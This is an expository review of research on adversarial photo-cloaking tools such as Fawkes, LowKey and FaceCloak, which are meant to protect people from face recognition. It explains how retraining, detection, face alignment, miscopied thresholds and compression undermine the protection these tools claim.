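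Training a recogniser to identify people in altered photos is much easier than adversarial training, because the perturbation in a posted photo stays the same when the recogniser's weights change. This could even happen by accident, since many people will have both altered and unaltered photos online, and a recogniser trained on both learns to ignore the perturbation.

The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people. On photos of 20 others, it distinguished altered from unaltered pictures with 99.8% accuracy for both Fawkes and LowKey. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures was 99.4% accurate on LowKey pictures, but one trained only on LowKey pictures was 71.9% accurate on Fawkes pictures. An operator could use such a detector to discard a person's altered photos and keep the rest. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that police might take an interest in people who alter their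 photos.

A tool could in principle add a secret random element for each user, so that training a face recognition model on one user's altered photos wouldn't help it recognize another's. The researchers describe designing such a tool as an open problem.

### Waiting for a better recogniser

The operator of a face recogniser may defeat these tools just by upgrading it, even without knowing they exist. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, which its designers had used as a surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, used a newer surrogate and fooled it every time. It also fooled several other established recognisers, but failed against MagFace and a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace, but the adapted CLIP misidentified its users only 16% of the time, compared with about 8% for ordinary photos.

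The dates don't quite fit the argument about waiting. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results show that the tools failed against recognisers that weren't used to develop them, but those recognisers weren't necessarily newer than the tools.

An experiment on ImageNet tests the effect of time more directly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels on four networks available in 2015, then tried them on networks from later years:

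| Network | Year | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on far more images | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| Vision transformer | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The researchers overstate their result when they call the old perturbations nearly ineffective against later networks, since the 2020 network still lost 26 points of accuracy. Progress was also uneven, and one network from 2019 reached only 26% accuracy on the altered images. But an operator needs only one good network that resists the old perturbations.

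Updating the tool doesn't protect photos that have already been collected. Version 1.0 of Fawkes always fooled one recogniser, but when half of a user's photos carried the original perturbation and half carried the newer version 1.0 perturbation, that recogniser was wrong only 6% of the time. A single unaltered photo also removed much of the protection. An operator could therefore rely on pictures posted before the first of these tools appeared, and most social media users have some.

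The more resistant recognisers were slightly less accurate on ordinary photos, but an operator can combine one with a more accurate recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used the resistant network only when MagFace found no close match. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos needed the second network, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's.

These tests used curated celebrity photos and only 530 people, which makes recognition easier than in a search through millions. On the other hand, they counted only the closest match, and police might accept a list of fifty candidates.

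Someone who alters the picture to be identified, for example by wearing printed glasses, has an advantage because the operator has to choose a recogniser first. But an operator who keeps the picture can try again later with a better recogniser.

### What the makers of the tools say

The designers of Fawkes and LowKey don't seem to have published a direct reply. When Fawkes came out, Ben Zhao, one of its designers, told the University of Chicago computer science department's website that he expected "short term countermeasures" but thought such tools would matter in the long run. In a later article there, a member of the team argued that companies will always find loopholes in the law and that tools like Fawkes fill the gap. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude the opposite, that only legislation can help.

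*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey written partly by the designers of Fawkes, makes a narrower claim for such tools. It assumes an operator who works at scale and isn't looking for anyone in particular, and it accepts that current tools will probably fail against a more targeted effort. This doesn't answer the criticism, because an operator can defeat a tool for all its users at once with one round of extra training, without singling anyone out.

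The team behind Glaze, a University of Chicago tool that protects artworks from AI models, replied to an attack on it. They wrote that artists know the struggle is continuing and will treat their images again as the tool improves. For portraits, treating an image again helps only with copies that nobody has collected yet.

### Testing on the wrong input

Even against today's recognisers, many published protection rates are too high. Deployed systems align and crop a face before they compute its embedding. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen protection methods published between 2021 and 2026, mostly by reading their code. Only one, TIP-IM from 2021, aligned faces in its evaluation. Of the others, seven shrank the whole photograph to the size the recogniser needs, four cropped a box around the face, and one didn't document its procedure.

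Researchers altered 1,000 portraits and gave the same files to recognisers in two ways to measure the difference. They computed each perturbation on three of four standard recognisers and tested it on the fourth. An alteration succeeded if the altered photo's similarity to the original fell below the threshold that gives a 1% false match rate.

They used two attacks, ordinary MI-FGSM with a budget of 16 levels and an earlier method of their own, in which a network sets how much each pixel may change. I call the second one the allocating attack in the tables below.

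| Attack | Recognisers | Whole photo | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Four standard | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Allocating attack | Four standard | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Three newer | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Allocating attack | Three newer | 75.5% | 35.1% |

On the standard recognisers, MI-FGSM lost 30.5 points, more than half its apparent protection, while the allocating attack lost 6.9 points. Both attacks did much worse on the newer recognisers, which neither had used as surrogates. MI-FGSM gave almost no protection against these newer recognisers once the faces were aligned.

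A similar MI-FGSM attack lost 38 to 55 points on the newer recognisers when a widely used recognition library did all the detecting, aligning and comparing, so the loss doesn't come from a peculiarity of the researchers' own alignment code.

### Why alignment weakens the perturbation

Most of the loss came from resampling, the calculation of new pixel values when a picture changes size. Resampling accounted for 26.6 points of the loss for MI-FGSM and 9.5 for the allocating attack. Cropping away the background accounted for 4.7 points for MI-FGSM and 0.4 for the allocating attack, and rotating the face upright accounted for at most 1.5.

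Suppose a program halves the length of a row of pixels by keeping every second one, and a perturbation alternates between +16 and −16. If the program keeps pixels 1, 3 and 5, the recogniser gets +16 everywhere. If it keeps pixels 2, 4 and 6, the recogniser gets −16 everywhere, the reverse of what the attacker intended. A smoother perturbation, with long runs of +16 and −16, would be almost unchanged either way.

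MI-FGSM produces mostly fine patterns of this kind. Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the sampling positions by half a pixel of the shrunken image (just over one pixel of the original) and changed nothing else. On one recogniser, this reduced MI-FGSM's success rate from 66.0% to 10.5%. The allocating attack produces smoother perturbations, and its success rate fell by at most 3.5 percentage points on any recogniser.

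The allocating attack is sensitive to scale instead. The test photos were 256 pixels wide, and the aligned crop covered about 199 of those pixels. When both are shrunk to 112 pixels wide, the face is 1.28 times as large in the aligned crop as in the full photo. On one recogniser, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the face was at the scale the attack had been optimised for, and 71.0% of the time at 1.28 times that scale.

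Some of the apparent transfer between recognisers also came from resizing. Three of the four standard recognisers take 112-by-112 images, so a perturbation made for two of them is sampled at the same positions by the third. The fourth, FaceNet, takes 160-by-160 images. When the researchers made FaceNet use the others' sampling positions, MI-FGSM's loss from alignment grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points.

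### Measuring the loss without a threshold

An effect can be large even when two success rates differ only slightly. The success rate of an attack that almost never works has little room to fall, and an attack that nearly always works can lose much of its margin before any photo is recognised again. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compare the similarities themselves.

Write s for an altered photo's similarity to its original and τ for the threshold. The photo's margin is τ − s, which is positive when the alteration works. Aligning the face changes the margin by

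(τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (s_aligned − s_whole).

An unaltered photo has a similarity of 1 to itself both ways, so its margin changes only by the first bracket. Subtracting that leaves

s_whole − s_aligned,

which contains no threshold. A negative result means that the altered photo resembles its original more closely after alignment, so the whole-photo test overstated the protection. For example, suppose a photo has a similarity of 0.30 against a threshold of 0.40 with the whole picture, and 0.45 against a threshold of 0.29 after alignment. Its margin falls from 0.10 to −0.16. Of that drop of 0.26, the thresholds account for 0.11 and the photo for 0.15.

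The table shows both measures for MI-FGSM in a separate run on 300 photos.

| Budget, in brightness levels | 8 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, whole photo | 3.2% | 59.6% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Points lost after alignment | 2.7 | 22.2 | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Change in similarity | −0.030 | −0.037 | −0.032 | −0.028 |

The loss in points varies eightfold, but the change in similarity hardly varies. Measured by the change in similarity, the effect of alignment was 2.2 times as large on the newer recognisers as on the standard ones for MI-FGSM, and 10.7 times as large for the allocating attack. This measure shows how far a test is off, but it doesn't show how well anyone is protected, which still depends on a threshold.

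### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, one for each standard recogniser. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to code from July 2021 but found no paper with an explanation of where they came from. The thresholds are meant to give a false match rate of 1%, but the rate was 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike, so they need a higher threshold.

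A threshold that is too low makes dodging look less successful than it is and impersonation look more successful. For MobileFace, the copied threshold is 0.302, while the right one for whole photographs is 0.402. With the copied threshold, a similarity of 0.35 counts as a match, so an altered photo with that similarity to the person's real face is a failed dodge, and one with that similarity to a chosen stranger is a successful impersonation.

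Correcting the thresholds cut the success rate of AMT-GAN, a makeup-transfer method, from 30.2% to 14.1%, and that of DiffAM from 31.6% to 14.7%. The DiffAM figures should be read with some caution because its designers had reported 75.79%, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could explain only a small part of the difference. For impersonation, they found no clear loss from alignment once the thresholds were right.

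The usual test also understates how well TIP-IM works. TIP-IM computes its perturbation on aligned faces, and its dodging rate was 17.8% on whole photographs but 42.9% on aligned faces. Published results may therefore rank methods incorrectly as well as overstate the protection they give.

### Optimising for the aligned face

The remedy is to include alignment when computing the perturbation, as LowKey did in 2021. At each step, Parlayıcı and colleagues' program randomly picks either the whole photo or an aligned crop, and carries the gradient back through the resizing to the original pixels. It also moves the facial landmarks slightly, because different detectors place them about three pixels apart.

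On aligned faces, this raised the success rate against the standard recognisers from 24.4% to 74.6% for MI-FGSM and from 86.0% to 98.2% for the allocating attack. Against the newer recognisers and Face++, the gains ranged from 24 to 58 percentage points. The table compares the laboratory results for one recogniser with those for two commercial services on about 100 photos. It uses Amazon's documented matching threshold for Rekognition.

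| Attack | Laboratory, whole photo | Laboratory, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| MI-FGSM, optimised for alignment | 76% | 65% | 57% | 54% |
| Allocating attack | 100% | 72% | 62% | 18% |
| Allocating attack, optimised for alignment | 99% | 99% | 89% | 74% |

The aligned test predicted the services' behaviour much better than the whole-photo test did. Rekognition still matched about a quarter of the photos altered by the strongest attack.

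These tests compared altered photos with the originals rather than searching a large gallery. In a further test, Parlayıcı and colleagues compared altered photos with up to nine other pictures of the same person, and alignment still lowered MI-FGSM's score by 27.5 points. None of the recognisers had trained on the altered photos, so the results don't show whether the improved perturbations would still work after the retraining that defeated Fawkes and LowKey.

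### Compression, noise and purification

Websites usually compress uploaded photos as JPEGs, which discards fine detail. Parlayıcı and colleagues compressed altered photos and tested them as whole pictures. At a low JPEG quality of 30, MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 55.9% to 28.7%, while the allocating attack's fell only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Smooth perturbations survive compression for much the same reason they survive a shift in sampling positions.

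*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* reports similar differences at a quality of 90, which is closer to what a website might use. Compression weakened Fawkes and OPOM, a method that computes one perturbation for all of a person's photos, but had little effect on AMT-GAN's makeup. Random noise weakened all three, AMT-GAN least. The test used 100 photos on which the alterations had worked especially well, so it shows that compression and noise can weaken the protection, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary collection.

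An operator could also try to remove the perturbation with diffusion purification, but the tests above don't measure how well this works on altered faces. An operator with access to the protection tool may not need purification, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues overcame the protection with a short period of extra training.

### How visible is strong protection?

The MI-FGSM results suggest that faint perturbations give little protection against an unknown recogniser. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 levels, it succeeded 3.2% of the time on whole photographs and about 0.5% after alignment. It needed 32 levels, an eighth of the full range from black to white, to exceed 90% after alignment. Better methods need smaller changes, but the allocating attack still changes some pixels by up to 26 levels.

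Concentrating the change on useful parts of the face does less damage to the photo. SSIM measures image similarity, with identical pictures scoring 1. Photos altered by MI-FGSM with a budget of 16 levels scored 0.64, while those altered by the allocating attack scored 0.89. Optimising for alignment changed these scores by no more than 0.01, so the extra protection didn't come from a more visible change. SSIM only approximates human judgment, and someone might still reject a portrait that scores 0.89.

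How much a photo must change also depends on the recogniser. *Privacy protection based on mask template* (2022) reports that Fawkes fooled ArcFace and Face++ with barely visible changes. Another recogniser, called BCE in the paper, stayed more than 90% accurate until the limit on structural dissimilarity reached about 0.018. Protection exceeded 90% only above 0.02, nearly three times the limit of 0.007 in the original Fawkes experiments. At that level, noise covered the main features of the face, and the paper describes the pictures as unfit for use.

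*Ulixes* (2020), which describes a competing method, reports that *Face-Off* cut the accuracy of three commercial services by about half, but describes its noise as very intrusive and its processing as slow.

### Do the newest methods escape these problems?

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, from September 2025, argues that perturbations can't protect faces reliably, for four reasons:

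- Operators keep updating their recognisers.
- No perturbation can fool every recogniser.
- Ordinary image processing can remove the perturbation.
- The usual formula limits the visible change first and then seeks as much privacy as that limit allows.

The evidence for the first reason is strong, but the evidence for the others is less decisive. The paper doesn't prove that a perturbation that works against all recognisers is impossible, though nobody has shown one. Smooth perturbations survive compression well. A designer can also reverse the order of priorities, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does.

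The paper also tested Fawkes, OPOM and AMT-GAN on Amazon's service and Face++, and most of the altered photos still matched their originals. The paper attributes this to updates to the services since the methods came out. But the original tests differed in other ways. For example, Shan and colleagues had uploaded Fawkes photos to the services and then searched with unaltered ones. Four more methods failed on Face++, but those pictures were cropped from other work, and any resizing or compression could have weakened the alterations.

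The paper's own alternative, PerceptFace, isn't reliably private either, since Guo and colleagues' retrained recogniser still identified most of the people in its photos.

Protego, from 2026, is designed to work at any head pose. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, its evaluation counts how often a search finds the right person, which avoids the copied thresholds. However, the evaluation crops a box around the face without aligning it, and results on such crops can differ a lot from results on aligned faces. On one newer recogniser, the same MI-FGSM files succeeded 10% of the time with a box crop and 20% after alignment.

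Guo and colleagues' independent test, described earlier, is more informative. It suggests that Protego works well against an operator who does nothing to counter it, but poorly against one who trains on photographs it has altered.

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs only one photo of its user. A generative model turns that photo into a small set of synthetic pictures of the same person, with different poses, lighting and expressions; eight are enough. The program then computes one perturbation, or mask, that moves the embeddings of all these pictures towards the most distant face in a gallery and away from the nearest. It allows larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail, where people notice them less. The user can add the finished mask to any later photo with almost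 no computation.

Yahn and colleagues searched for masked faces with six recognisers, using three surrogates in turn. The figures are the average share of searches in which the right person was not the closest match, or was not among the five closest.

| Surrogate | FaceCloak, closest | Best earlier method, closest | FaceCloak, five closest | Best earlier method, five closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
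| ArcFace | 85.4% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 71.0% |
| CosFace | 86.7% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| Softmax | 88.3% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 73.3% |

This is a clear improvement on earlier methods that use one mask per person, and ranking the matches avoids disputes about thresholds. But the right person was still among the five closest matches in about a fifth of searches, and these recognisers had not trained on masked photos. The paper's formulas also take the distant face from the gallery that the recogniser searches. A real user wouldn't have access to that gallery, though another large collection could probably supply a similar face.

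The mask moves all of a user's photos towards the same distant face, so the masked photos may also match one another. An operator who collected enough of them could try to average them to estimate the mask, and then subtract it.
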